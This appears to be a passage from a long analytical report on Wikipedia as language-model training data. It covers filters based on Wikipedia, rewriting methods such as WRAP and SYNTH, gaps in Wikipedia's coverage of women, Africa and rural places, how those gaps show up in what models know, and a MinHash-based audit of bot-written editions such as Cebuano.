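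Their results support part of the objection. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored somewhat lower, but the researchers found no significant link between a country's scores and its economic output. Individuals' pages scored higher than organisations' pages, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Much of the apparent judgement of quality was a preference for subjects that Wikipedia covers well.

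### Do better test scores answer the objection?

Developers can reply that a filter should be judged by the model it produces, and that filtering improves models. There is good general evidence for the second claim. In DataComp-LM, the OpenHermes and ELI5 classifier added 2.7 points to the main score, and 4.4 points with better training settings. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered against several reference sets. The models generally answered more school science questions correctly as the filter became stricter.

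But the same experiments cast doubt on the idea that a filter works by finding text like its reference set. With most of the sets, filtering more strictly past a certain point made the models worse at predicting the reference text, even as their test scores rose. Nait Saada and colleagues explain that a classifier ranks a page by the probability of finding such a page in the reference set divided by the probability of finding it on the ordinary web. A kind of page that makes up 2% of the reference set and 1% of the web has a ratio of 2, while one that makes up 0.1% of the reference set and 0.001% of the web has a ratio of 100. The classifier ranks the second kind far higher, although it is rarer in the reference set. Filtering therefore helps mainly by removing pages typical of the low-quality web.

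This probably also explains why Lucy and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.38) between the subjects that two Wikipedia-based filters favoured. The perplexity filter measures only how likely a page's text would be on Wikipedia, while the classifier also measures how much the page differs from the ordinary web.

Science scores rose most when the reference set was questions from the science test itself, so gains on a test may partly reflect how closely the chosen pages resemble it. Nait Saada and colleagues did not try Wikipedia as a reference set, and in DataComp-LM's comparison, using it as one gave a lower main score than using no classifier. The reply is therefore a good argument for filtering but a weak one for using Wikipedia as the reference set.

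Standard tests also measure the wrong thing here, because they use exam questions in edited English, while the objection concerns how well a model understands people who write less formally or about other subjects. Neither Gururangan and colleagues nor Lucy and colleagues trained models on the filtered text. The missing experiment is to train one model with a Wikipedia-based filter and another without, then compare them on text by the people whose pages the filter removes.

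### Rewriting web pages in Wikipedia's style

Developers can rewrite poor pages instead of filtering them out. Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, WRAP, in *Rephrasing the Web*. They split pages from C4, the cleaned Common Crawl collection, into pieces of at most 300 tokens, because longer pieces often lost information when rewritten. They asked a 7-billion-parameter model to paraphrase each piece in English "as in sentences on Wikipedia". Other versions used simple language, difficult language, or a question-and-answer format. They mixed rewritten and original text in equal parts so that a model trained on the mix would still learn to handle typing errors and untidy pages.

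The headline gains were large. Maini and colleagues report reaching the same performance with about a third of the computing. On eight general tests, 1.3-billion-parameter models averaged 49.4 with rewritten text and 47.4 without it. These gains came from the question-and-answer version, however. The team compared the styles directly in models trained on 150 billion tokens, all derived from the same 35 billion tokens of web text:

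| Training text | General tests | Specialised tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages and Wikipedia style | 46.7 | 40.8 |
| Original pages and questions and answers | 48.4 | 45.0 |
| Wikipedia style only | 45.8 | 42.7 |
| Questions and answers only | 48.2 | 43.8 |

The question-and-answer style did better each time. When the mixture included original pages, the gap on the specialised tests was 4.2 points, but most of it came from one of the five, a medical test where the two models scored 46.2 and 62.2. Without that test, the gap is 1.3 points. Wikipedia style helped more when the team measured how well models predicted new text of many kinds, though no style was best for every kind.

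Producing 85 billion tokens of rewritten text took about 25,000 graphics-processor hours, roughly four times as many as training one of the 1.3-billion-parameter models. Developers can reuse the text to train later models. Rewriting cannot add facts, because a paraphrase should contain only what the original page contained.

NVIDIA adopted the idea for *Nemotron-CC* (2024), a much larger English web collection. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a high-quality part of it scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than one trained on DataComp-LM's own collection. NVIDIA had also changed its filters, so the gain cannot be credited to rewriting alone. According to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Wikipedia style was one of five forms NVIDIA used, along with question-and-answer pairs, condensed versions, textbook-like passages and lists of facts. That study's own collection,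 FinePhrase, contains 486 billion rewritten tokens. It uses teaching formats instead and outperformed earlier synthetic sets.

Such instructions still usually use Wikipedia as the example of good plain prose. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) asks for English "as in texts on Wikipedia", and *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) rewrites Portuguese pages in four styles, one of them encyclopedic. The instruction works only because the rewriting model learned Wikipedia's style during its own training.

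### Synthetic text grown from Wikipedia articles

In late 2025, PleIAs, the French company behind Common Corpus, rewrote Wikipedia's content in other forms, rather than rewriting web pages in Wikipedia's style. Its *SYNTH* announcement describes a dataset that starts from 50,000 "vital" articles, which cover the subjects Wikipedia's editors list as most important. Language models expanded these articles into mathematics exercises, creative writing, answers based on sources, and other problems with worked solutions.

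According to a copy of its description on AlphaNeural, the dataset has 79.6 million samples, or about 75 billion tokens, generated from 58,698 articles. Each article produced an average of about 1,360 samples and 1.3 million tokens, many times its own length. The articles came from Wikimedia Enterprise's structured files, so the starting text did not have the gaps that deleted templates leave.

PleIAs trained two small models on the set, Baguettotron with about 300 million parameters and Monad with 57 million, and describes them as state of the art. It argues that common benchmarks are collections of school exercises, so a model should practise on exercises from the start. Because the training text resembles the tests, high benchmark scores are easier to achieve but also harder to interpret. The scores also do not separate the value of Wikipedia from the value of the exercises. Repeating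 the process with textbooks in place of Wikipedia would separate them.

SYNTH also makes a model depend more on Wikipedia's choice of subjects than filtering does. Filtered web text can still include a page on a subject that no encyclopedia covers, but SYNTH starts only from what Wikipedia's editors considered vital.

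## What an encyclopedia leaves out

Developers who train models on Wikipedia, or on other text filtered by its likeness to Wikipedia, pass on its editors' choice of subjects and their writing style. Critics often call this text unrepresentative, but whether it is depends on what it is supposed to represent.

### Representative of what?

A sample is representative if each group has the same share of it as of the population behind it. A body of text can be representative in at least four respects:

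- People: the subjects of the articles, or their authors, match the population in sex, ethnicity and so on.
- Places: each country or region gets text in proportion to its inhabitants.
- Topics: medicine, sport, cooking and law get space in proportion to some measure of importance, such as what readers look up.
- Ways of using language: dialects, levels of formality, and kinds of speech and writing appear about as often as people use them.

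The usual measure divides the observed share by the expected one:

representation ratio = share of the text ÷ share of the reference population

WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteers who write Wikipedia biographies of women, put the number of biographies in the English edition at 2,135,812 on 20 June 2026, of which 20.38% were about women. That is about two fifths (0.41) of the share women would have under an even split.

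How much an encyclopedia seems to leave out depends on what it is compared with. Its coverage of women could be compared with their share of all people, which is half, or with their share of the generals, bishops and professors of past centuries, which is far smaller. Coverage could also be compared with what readers want. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on gaps in Wikidata, cites a study that found a gap between richer and poorer countries in the coverage of their citizens, and that this gap was larger than users' information needs would suggest.

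Wikipedia has articles in more than 300 languages, which few other sources can match, but nearly all of them are in a single formal style. A corpus can also cover a language without covering the countries where people speak it. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a catalogue of language datasets by country, found that 79.2% of its combinations of country and task had no dataset known to represent the country. Wikipedia has a single Portuguese edition, so a developer who includes it can claim to cover Portuguese and still have little text about Angola or Mozambique.

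### How the rules exclude material

Wikipedia's notability and verifiability rules favour people who already appear in print. A footballer who plays one season in a league that newspapers follow can have an article, but a midwife who delivers half the children in a district that no newspaper covers cannot, even if many people would vouch for her. Johnson and Lescak note that the problem is worse in languages that have few sources or whose sources exist only on paper. Editors in those languages may have to rely on foreign sources, so their articles can present an outsider's view of local subjects.

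Editors cannot fill this gap themselves, because someone else has to publish a source first. The Wikimedia Foundation has therefore campaigned for more published coverage of women, according to Connecting Africa's *Wikimedia Foundation launches 'Wikipedia Needs More Women' campaign*.

The ban on original research excludes most oral knowledge. An editor who records an elderly fisherman explaining the local currents cannot use the recording as a source unless a reliable publisher releases it. Once an anthropologist publishes the explanation, it can enter the encyclopedia, but usually in the anthropologist's words. Tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words, is even less likely to get in. A mechanic may recognise a worn bearing by its sound, though no one has written down what to listen for.

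Wikipedia's neutrality and encyclopedic style exclude some kinds of writing. An article on grief describes theories of mourning but isn't written to console the reader. An article on a political dispute reports each side's arguments without supporting either. Wikipedia also bars instruction manuals, so its article on bread explains fermentation but not how to fix dough that hasn't risen. First-person accounts, jokes and conversation appear only as quotations. The lack of such text probably contributed to the Comma models' weak scores on everyday scenes.

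Some of this material exists elsewhere on the wikis. Editors argue, persuade and apologise on talk pages, and Johnson and colleagues recommend that developers use these pages more. They also recommend Wikisource, where volunteers have transcribed works in languages that have historically had little text online.

Editors could in principle fill Wikipedia's gaps in its coverage of people and places by writing the missing biographies and articles on towns. Filling its gaps in style would mean adding advice, argument and personal testimony, and Wikipedia would then no longer be an encyclopedia.

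### Who and where: the latest counts

The biography figure comes from Wikidata, which records a gender for most of the people it lists. A wider count covers everyone in the database, including people with no Wikipedia article. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) compares the gender, citizenship and birthplace of 6.5 million people in Wikidata with those of the world's population, using records downloaded on 6 August 2026.

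Many of those records are incomplete. Only 38% of the people had a recorded citizenship, and they averaged about two each, so some people count more than once. Kronk could classify the birthplaces of only 28% as urban or rural. The result for rural births probably exaggerates the gap, because villages are more likely to lack the coordinates the method relied on, and because the map reflects recent settlement. A village of 1850 that has since become a suburb counts as urban. Comparing citizenships with today's population has a similar fault, since Europe held a larger share of the world's people a century ago.

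Articles by country are harder to count. allAfrica's *African Science and Tech 'Missing' From Wikipedia* reports that in 2025 the Foundation's chief communications officer, Anusha Alikhan, gave Africa's share of Wikipedia's articles and editors, but it does not explain how the Foundation decided which articles were about Africa. Alikhan added that less than 1% of the articles about Africa covered science and technology, so these topics are scarce even within Wikipedia's limited coverage of the continent.

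The most recent detailed world map appears to be the Oxford Internet Institute's *Wikipedia's Global Geography*, which used more than 7 million geotags (coordinates that editors attach to articles on places and events) from early 2018. It found content still concentrated in Europe and North America, but less so than in an earlier survey. The institute's November 2012 count covered 44 language editions. Slightly more than half of the 3.3 million geotagged articles fell inside a circle containing about 2.5% of the world's land, according to *Geographically Uneven Coverage of Wikipedia*. The institute's *Information Imbalance* put Africa's share at 2.6%, when the continent had 14% of the world's people. The rise in Africa's share to about 10% by 2025 may be partly real, but the two figures probably count different things.

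*Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025), by Wiki Education, an organisation that trains students and academics to edit, reports the results of the Wikimedia Foundation's 2024 survey of editors. Of those who responded, 80% identified as men, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse. Respondents could choose more than one gender, and the results depend on who chose to answer. They appear to be the latest published, though the Foundation sent out the next round on 16 April 2026 (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Community Insights 2026*).

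| What the count covers | Share found | Reference share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women among English Wikipedia's biographies, 2026 | 20.4% | 50% | 0.41 |
| Western Europe and North America among citizenships in Wikidata, 2026 | 53% | 14% | 3.8 |
| Rural places among birthplaces in Wikidata, 2026 | 2.5% | 27.4% | 0.09 |
| Africa among Wikipedia's articles, 2025 | About 10% | About 19% | 0.5 |
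| Africans among Wikipedia's editors, 2025 | 2% | About 19% | 0.1 |
| Women among Wikipedia's editors, 2024 | 14% | 50% | 0.28 |
| Black people among American editors, 2024 | 3% | 14.2% | 0.21 |
| Hispanic people among American editors, 2024 | 3.2% | 19.5% | 0.16 |

Each ratio is one share divided by the other. Kronk gives 5.5 for Western Europe and North America, which does not follow from the published shares.

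In most of these rows, the gap is wider for editors than for subjects. Africa has about half the articles expected for its population but only a tenth of the editors, so people elsewhere must have written much of Wikipedia's content about the continent.

### Wikipedia's own gaps and those it copies

If newspapers and scholars wrote little about women, an encyclopedia that relies on them will have few articles about women even if its editors treat everyone alike. To separate this effect from bias among editors, researchers need a list, compiled independently of Wikipedia, of people who merit an article. They can then check which people on the list have one.

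*It's a Man's Wikipedia?* (Wagner, Garcia and colleagues, 2015) checked six language editions against three lists of notable people. In most editions, a slightly larger share of the listed women than of the listed men had an article, but the difference was not significant. Articles about women were longer, with a median of 458 words against 412 for men on the largest list.

The test needed lists that were independent of Wikipedia, but two of the three depended on it. The largest, from the database Freebase, drew partly on Wikipedia. Another, Pantheon, included only people who already had articles in more than 25 language editions, so almost everyone on it was bound to appear in the six that the team checked. The third came from a book on eminent artists and scientists before 1950 and was separate from Wikipedia, but only 88 of the 4,002 people on it were women. Equal coverage of the men and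 women on such a list means that Wikipedia adds little bias to a historian's choices, which may themselves be skewed.

A follow-up, *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (2016), found that the women with articles tended to be more notable than the men, which suggests that a woman had to be better known to get an article. Both results can be true, because the most famous people of either sex will have articles, while an unequal standard would matter most for people near the threshold for inclusion.

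*Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews two studies from 2026 that avoid the problem of fame by starting with everyone in a profession. For one, Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar listed the 5,825 tenured and tenure-track biologists at America's leading research universities and checked who had a biography on English Wikipedia. Until 2018, women were significantly less likely than men to have one. By 2024, they were 25% more likely, with 9.36% of women and 7.47% of men covered, according to WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers to Have* (2026).

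Those percentages work out to about 197 women and 278 men. Women were 36% of the biologists and 41% of those with biographies, so they were overrepresented on Wikipedia relative to the profession. Most of the biographies were still about men because universities had appointed more men.

The women with biographies had fewer publications and citations and shorter careers than the men. Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar think this shows that men now need more research than women to get a Wikipedia biography. Campaigns to add biographies of women probably explain much of the difference. Editors affiliated with Women in Red wrote 78 of the 163 biographies of women added since 2015.

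The other study, by Spagert, İnal and Wolf, surveyed 1,839 professors in Germany. Being a woman raised the odds of having an article in the German edition by about 40%, though this effect appeared only in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. How many papers a professor had published made no difference, but networking and activity on social media did. Working at a university of applied sciences, which focuses on professional training, cut the odds by more than 80%, a gap that counting articles by gender would miss.

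Professors are unusual in having public records and institutions that publicise their work, so neither result extends to athletes, politicians or people who died long ago. There is also evidence of unequal treatment within Wikipedia. Fortune's *Women's Wikipedia pages are more likely than men's to be nominated* (2021) reported Francesca Tripodi's finding that editors were more likely to nominate women's biographies for deletion than men's. Campaigns had recently created many of these articles, and new articles may attract more scrutiny, but whatever the cause, their authors have to do the extra work of defending them.

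Some gaps in the published record are as large as Wikipedia's. *Biographical articles in scientific literature* classified 190,350 biographical articles from 1945 to 2014 in the Web of Science, an index of scholarly journals. The share about women rose until the 1970s and then stayed at about 20%, close to the English Wikipedia's current figure. The match may be a coincidence, because journal obituaries and encyclopedia articles cover different people.

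In *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*, Koren (2025) tried to estimate what share of the people in an unbiased encyclopedia of a given size would be women. Koren started with the lists of essential subjects that Wikipedia's editors maintain. Women make up 8.2% of the 110 people on a short list, 10.2% of the 1,955 on a longer one and 16.8% of the 14,645 on the longest. On a list of everyone who ever lived, the share would be about half. Koren drew a rough line between these points and estimated about 25% for an encyclopedia as large as the English edition.

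With 25% as the reference, the ratio for women rises from 0.41 to about 0.8. On that estimate, history and the published record account for most of the gap from parity, and Wikipedia accounts for a smaller part. Koren calls the extrapolation rather pseudo-scientific. Wikipedia's editors also chose the lists behind it, so the benchmark already includes any bias the editors share.

Counting biographies also doesn't measure how editors write them. In Wagner and colleagues' sample, articles about women discussed marriage and family much more often than articles about men did, and were more likely to link to articles about men than the other way around. A model learns from these patterns as well as from who has an article. Adding more biographies of women won't remove the patterns if the new ones follow them too.

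Nobody appears to have made an equally clean separation for places. A comparable test would start from an official list, such as every town above a certain size, and count the towns that have an article of reasonable length. Programs have written entries for many such towns, so an article's length would matter more than whether it exists.

### From coverage to what a model knows

If a model learns facts by repeated exposure, gaps in its training text should reappear as gaps in its answers. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) supports this. The more often a fact occurred in the pretraining corpus, the more likely the model was to recall it. This pattern held in each language, appeared early in training, and became stronger later.

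*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) describes one way to estimate how often a corpus states a fact, which is to count the sentences that name both parts of it, such as a person and a birthplace. This method would count a sentence about a singer's concert in Lagos as a statement that the singer was born there. Such errors make the measurement less precise, but they are unlikely to create a strong relationship where none exists.

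*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) summarises two tests of how accurately models answer questions about different countries. In WorldBench, which asks for published economic figures, models made far more errors about poorer countries. In TiEBe, which turns Wikipedia's pages on past events into questions, models answered more accurately about events in the United States than about events in France or Brazil.

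*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model answers wrongly because it lacks the fact or because it has the fact but handles the language of the question poorly. Native speakers of Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics and translated them into English. The team asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States in all five languages, for a total of 1,500 items per model.

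In English, eight models averaged 20% on questions about Nigeria, 49% on the United Kingdom and 50% on the United States. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered scores on the Nigerian questions by 9 points, a much smaller drop than the gap of about 30 points between Nigeria and the other two countries. Scores barely improved when the models could read a question in a Nigerian language and answer in English, so most of the failures came from missing knowledge. Even the strongest models scored no more than 31% on Nigeria.

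Afolabi and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of Wikipedia articles in each language, a rough measure of how much text the language has online. Scores were highest in English, followed by Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. Languages with fewer articles generally scored lower, except for Pidgin. It has about 1,600 articles, the fewest of the five, but models understood it nearly as well as English, from which it takes much of its vocabulary.

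The size of a country's presence online cannot be the whole explanation, since the United States is far more prominent than the United Kingdom and their scores differ by only a point. Afolabi and colleagues go too far, however, in concluding that prominence does not cause the Nigerian gap. The relevant factor should be how often a particular figure appears in print, and British statistics may be repeated often enough that further exposure adds little.

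The way the answers were collected may also have widened the gap. For the British and American answers, an AI research assistant looked up the figures online and the question writers then checked them, so a search could find every answer. Nigerian experts supplied the Nigerian answers from official statistics. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from one survey report, so the test covers fewer independent facts than its size suggests.

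The gap depends heavily on the kind of fact. On English question sets covering all 54 African countries, the best model tested scored 96% on culture and 98% on politics but 26% on statistics. If encyclopedias cover African culture thinly, that did not prevent a strong model from answering the culture questions.

These correlations can predict where a model will be weak, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on it. They cannot show that a gap in Wikipedia caused the weakness, because the sources in the training set tend to lack the same things. A person or town with a long article usually also has more news reports, books and web pages.

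Experiments that change the training text provide evidence that the text itself matters. For example, extra training on Wikipedia sentences improved T5's trivia answers. To measure the effect of a coverage gap, researchers could choose a few hundred little-documented towns, write articles about a random half of them, add the articles to the training data and compare how accurately the model answers questions about the two halves.

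Benchmarks may hide these gaps because they often have the same ones. A model that lacks facts about most of the world's towns could still do well on questions about the places Wikipedia covers best. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) found that only 362 questions (8.4%) in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, referred to the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Of these, 117 asked for the founding dates of towns in Colombia. Without the Colombian questions, the share falls to 5.4%. *Dataset Geography* (2021) similarly criticises two multilingual tests of factual knowledge, which lean towards the West because they rely on Wikipedia.

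### Campaigns, other sources and the open web

Wikipedia's defenders can point to progress on representation. Women's share of the English edition's biographies was below 16% when Women in Red started in 2015, passed 20% in December 2024 and has kept rising. Connecting Africa reports that biographies and other content about women from sub-Saharan Africa grew by 26% across the Foundation's projects between 2022 and 2024. In Wiki Education's 2024 programmes, 58% of participants were women and 14.9% were Black, a little above the Black share of the American population.

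Progress is slow because there are already so many biographies. Wikipedia's WikiProject Women in Red counted 430,722 women among 2,119,863 biographies on 14 March 2026. Comparing this with the June figures gives a net increase of about 15,900 biographies, of which about 4,600 (roughly 29%) were about women. If that proportion holds, the overall share will slowly approach 29% but never pass it. That would be enough to close the gap under Koren's rough benchmark, but it would leave the ratio below 0.6 when measured against parity.

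Other sources can also fill the gaps. In a mixture like Olmo 3's, where wikis are a tiny share of the tokens, web pages supply much of the advice, conversation and personal writing that Wikipedia leaves out. But developers often filter web pages by how closely they resemble encyclopedic or educational text, which removes some of this informal writing. Books may not fill the gaps either. Gururangan and colleagues report that the most common authors in Books3, a large collection of books once widely used in training, were American and British. In OpenWebText, a copy of the Reddit-based collection behind GPT-2, 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the documents.

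The strongest defence of Wikipedia is that the open web may be more skewed. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compared the two directly in one respect, their use of American and British English, in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* They took 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as different spellings of the same word, and measured how often each corpus used the American one. They also scored longer stretches of text for grammar, style and common phrases.

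| Corpus | American spellings | American vocabulary | American by wider measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 72.9% | 61.4% | 72.2% |
| C4 (web pages) | 75.1% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| RedPajama (mixed, sample) | 76.0% | 66.1% | 72.4% |
| Dolma (mixed, sample) | 77.3% | 67.8% | 75.1% |
| RefinedWeb (web pages) | 77.3% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| BookCorpus (books) | 86.8% | 75.0% | 79.9% |

Wikipedia is the least American of the six on every measure, though by only 0.2 points on the widest one. Its guidelines let articles use the English of the country they concern, which may explain part of the difference. The comparison covers only two prestigious standard forms of English, so it does not measure Nigerian or Indian usage, or informal speech.

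The studies measure geography in ways that don't show whether Wikipedia or the open web favours rich countries more. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) located the servers behind 100,000 pages from each of five web-based corpora and found most of them in the United States, but a server's location is a poor guide to where an author lives or what a page is about. *Mapping Languages* (2020) estimated that the amount of online text from a country depends on its population, internet access and income per person, so the open web also favours rich countries. Comparing it with Wikipedia would require identifying the people and places named in equal samples of both and calculating the same ratio for each.

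Other text is less likely to fill Wikipedia's gaps in languages with little text online. An English model can train on billions of web pages, but in Yorùbá or Igbo, Wikipedia may be one of the largest clean sources available. Whatever its editors have left out will then be missing from a much larger share of the model's training text.

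## Bot-written and machine-translated pages in smaller language editions

When a language has little other text online, how well a model learns it depends heavily on how its Wikipedia articles were written. In some smaller editions, a computer program produced most of the pages. In others, people who don't speak the language pasted in text from translation software. Developers who judge an edition by its page count or by Wikipedia's general reputation won't notice these problems.

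### Why page counts mislead

A bot-written article is one that a program produces by filling a fixed sentence pattern with data from a database. The most productive such program is Lsjbot, written by the Swedish physicist Sverker Johansson. Given a database of beetles or rivers, it writes a short article on each entry without using a language model. In 2014 it was adding up to 10,000 articles a day.

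Johansson ran Lsjbot on the Swedish, Waray and Cebuano editions. He is not fluent in Cebuano, his wife's native language. The Cebuano edition grew from about 30,000 articles at the end of 2012 to a million in July 2014 and five million in August 2017. A bot had created 99.12% of the articles, according to an administrator's count reported in GMA Network's *Cebuano Wikipedia, the world's second-largest Wiki edition*. In November 2026 the edition had 6.1 million articles and 245 active users, or about 25,000 articles per active user. The edition in Waray, another Philippine language, had 1.27 million articles and about 80 active users.

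The subjects of bot-written articles depend on which databases were available. In July 2015, 95.8% of the Cebuano edition's 1.21 million articles were about living things and 3.3% were about towns and cities. Training text from this edition therefore contains a great deal about insects and very little about daily life in Cebu. People in the Philippines don't seem to use the edition much. The Philippines accounted for about 11% of its page views in 2021, and China for 30%.

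Johansson has defended the bot by arguing that young white men write most of the other articles, which reflect their interests. His argument has some merit, because a program that works through a complete list of towns does not skip the poor ones. A short entry can also help someone who looks up a particular beetle. A model learning a language gains much less from these entries, because it learns almost nothing new from the ten-thousandth copy of a sentence pattern. Many of the Cebuano pages also contain errors of grammar or fact, and the edition has too few people to correct them.

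### How MinHash finds near-copies

Bot-written articles are hard to find by searching for identical pages, because each one has a different name and different figures. Developers instead look for pages that are nearly the same. They cut each page into overlapping pieces, such as runs of three words, and calculate the Jaccard similarity:

similarity = number of pieces in both pages ÷ number of pieces in either page

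The invented pages "Orrin is a river in Norway" and "Skerra is a river in Norway" each have four three-word pieces. Together they have five different pieces and share three, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

Comparing the full sets of text pieces for every pair of pages would take far too long in a large edition, because six million pages make about 18 trillion pairs. MinHash instead replaces each page with a short list of numbers. It uses hash functions, which turn any piece of text into a random-looking number but always give the same number for the same text. For each hash function, MinHash keeps only the smallest number produced by any piece of the page.

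| Piece | In which page | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orrin is a | First | 71 | 9 | 90 |
| Skerra is a | Second | 45 | 64 | 66 |
| is a river | Both | 12 | 52 | 75 |
| a river in | Both | 88 | 37 | 20 |
| river in Norway | Both | 30 | 80 | 53 |
| **Smallest, first page** | | 12 | 9 | 20 |
| **Smallest, second page** | | 12 | 37 | 20 |

The two pages have the same lowest number under two of the three hash functions, which gives an estimate of 0.67. The method works because each of the five pieces is equally likely to get the lowest number. The pages match whenever the lowest number falls on a shared piece, and the chance of that is 3/5, which is the Jaccard similarity. With 128 hash functions, the estimate is usually within a few hundredths of the true value.

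Locality-sensitive hashing sorts pages into groups by parts of their number lists, so the program compares only pages in the same group.

### An audit of every edition except English

Developers routinely clean web pages with filters of this kind but usually don't apply them to Wikipedia. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, applied three such filters in sequence to all the non-English editions. They reasoned that if a filter removes much of an edition, that text was not of high quality.

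| Filter | What it removes | Documents removed | Characters removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Characters from writing systems the edition does not officially use | 0.01% | 3.33% |
| Exact match | Pages with the same text as another page | 1% | 0.16% |
| MinHash | Pages with a similarity above 0.85 to another page | 28.33% | 8.18% |
| All three | | 29.36% | 11.68% |

The script filter keeps numbers and punctuation and deletes letters from other scripts. It emptied only 7,782 pages but cut a great deal from others. The Assamese article on Alexander Fleming, for example, was mostly a copy of the English one. In the Cherokee, Cree and Gothic editions, the filter removed Latin letters that came from placeholders, names and broken links.

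Tatariya and colleagues say that the vast majority of the removed characters came from low-resource or extinct languages. This may be true of the share of text each edition lost, but probably not of the total. The 3.33% of non-English text that was removed is, by a rough estimate, more than a billion characters, and the Cherokee, Cree and Gothic editions have only about 2,300 pages between them. Most of the removed characters probably came from large editions such as Russian and Japanese, which often print a foreign name in Latin letters beside their own spelling. Deleting those names leaves the same kind of gap in a sentence as deleting a template.

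Removing exact duplicates had little effect overall but a large effect on a few editions. The Yorùbá edition lost almost 60% of its 33,819 documents, many of which contained only the word "Ìtọ́kasí" (reference). Some of these pages probably have more content on the site, before conversion strips out their infoboxes and source lists. In Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, 48 pages about different places consisted of the same single sentence.

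MinHash removed by far the most. In Pangasinan, a Philippine language, it removed a series of pages on the country's regions that differed only in the name, population, number of households and area. It also removed 80% of the Cebuano edition, 58% of the Vietnamese, 47% of the Swedish and 35% of the Dutch. Together, these four editions lost about 7.6 million pages. The removed pages were short, so MinHash removed 28% of the documents but only 8% of the characters.

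### Four tiers

Tatariya and colleagues then sorted the editions into four tiers by the percentages of documents and characters that survived. They used k-means clustering, which groups points that lie close together, and chose the final grouping after several runs and some inspection by hand, so the boundaries depend partly on judgement.

| Tier | Text removed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Least | German, French, Japanese, Hausa, Igbo |
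| 2 | Some | Arabic, Dutch, Ukrainian, Swahili |
| 3 | Much | Swedish, Vietnamese, Serbian, Yorùbá |
| 4 | Most, by at least one measure | Cebuano, Waray, Tatar, Māori |

The tiers don't follow the size of an edition. Swedish is in the third tier despite its 2.6 million pages, while 113 editions in the languages with the least data are in the first. This is a problem for a widely used classification that ranks languages by the resources available to researchers, because it relies on Wikipedia page counts, so bot-written pages raise a language's rank.

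The filters tended to remove more from editions with more bot-written articles. The correlation between an edition's share of such articles and the share that MinHash removed was 0.63. The bot-written shares came from an earlier study, which estimated them at 99% for Cebuano, 90% for Waray and 68% for Swedish. An edition can also lose most of its pages for other reasons, as Yorùbá did.

The audit puts Greenlandic in the first tier and Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, in the second, although both editions contain a lot of bad machine translation. A nonsensical page passes all three filters if it uses the right alphabet and no other page resembles it. A developer can therefore use the tiers to judge how repetitive an edition is, but not whether its language is correct.

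### Do the filters improve models?

The next step was to train encoder models on the full editions and on the filtered ones. Encoders learn by filling in hidden words and are mostly used to classify text. If the models trained on filtered text did as well, the removed text had added little.

In the first experiment, Tatariya and colleagues trained small models of about 10 million parameters, each on one of 50 languages. They tested how well the models sorted sentences by topic and averaged five runs for each score. As a control, they also trained models on a random selection of articles the same size as the filtered edition.

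| Edition or tier | Full edition | Filtered | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, average | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Tier 2, average | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Tier 3, average | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Cebuano (tier 4) | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Acehnese (tier 3) | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Filtering made almost no difference on average. It helped Cebuano, which still had more than a million pages left after losing most of its repeated ones. It hurt Acehnese, a language of Sumatra, whose edition had only 13,000 pages and lost 54% of them, along with 42% of its characters. The Acehnese model already had little text to train on, and it learned some vocabulary even from repetitive pages. A developer should therefore filter a large edition more strictly than a small one, whatever the share of bot-written pages.

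The random selection is a control meant to show that the filters remove the right pages. In the first tier the filters remove little, so a random selection of the same size should contain nearly the whole edition and score about the same, but it scored ten points lower. Something other than the choice of articles probably differed between the runs, which makes the control less convincing in the other tiers too.

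The second experiment is closer to what developers do for small languages. The researchers continued training XLM-R, a multilingual model from Facebook, on editions in languages it had not learned. On the topic test, its average score over 29 languages rose from 0.59 to about 0.65, with hardly any difference between full and filtered text. The Acehnese result was reversed, at 0.53 with filtering and 0.45 without, but the unfiltered scores varied so much between runs that this could be chance.

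Filtering had a more consistent effect on Belebele, a reading test with four possible answers to each question. The adapted models had been trained on the task itself only in English. Those trained on full editions averaged 25%, the same as guessing, and those trained on filtered editions averaged 30%. The models trained on filtered editions did better in 16 of 17 languages. This is the best evidence that filtering improves a model, though 30% is still a poor score.

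The last experiment compared two multilingual models of about 100 million parameters, one trained on the full versions of the 100 editions with the most pages and the other on filtered versions. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the model trained on full editions averaged 0.44 and the one trained on filtered editions 0.43. Both scored about 25% on Belebele, even in English, which is chance on its four-option questions. Neither had learned the task, so those scores can't be used to compare the training texts.

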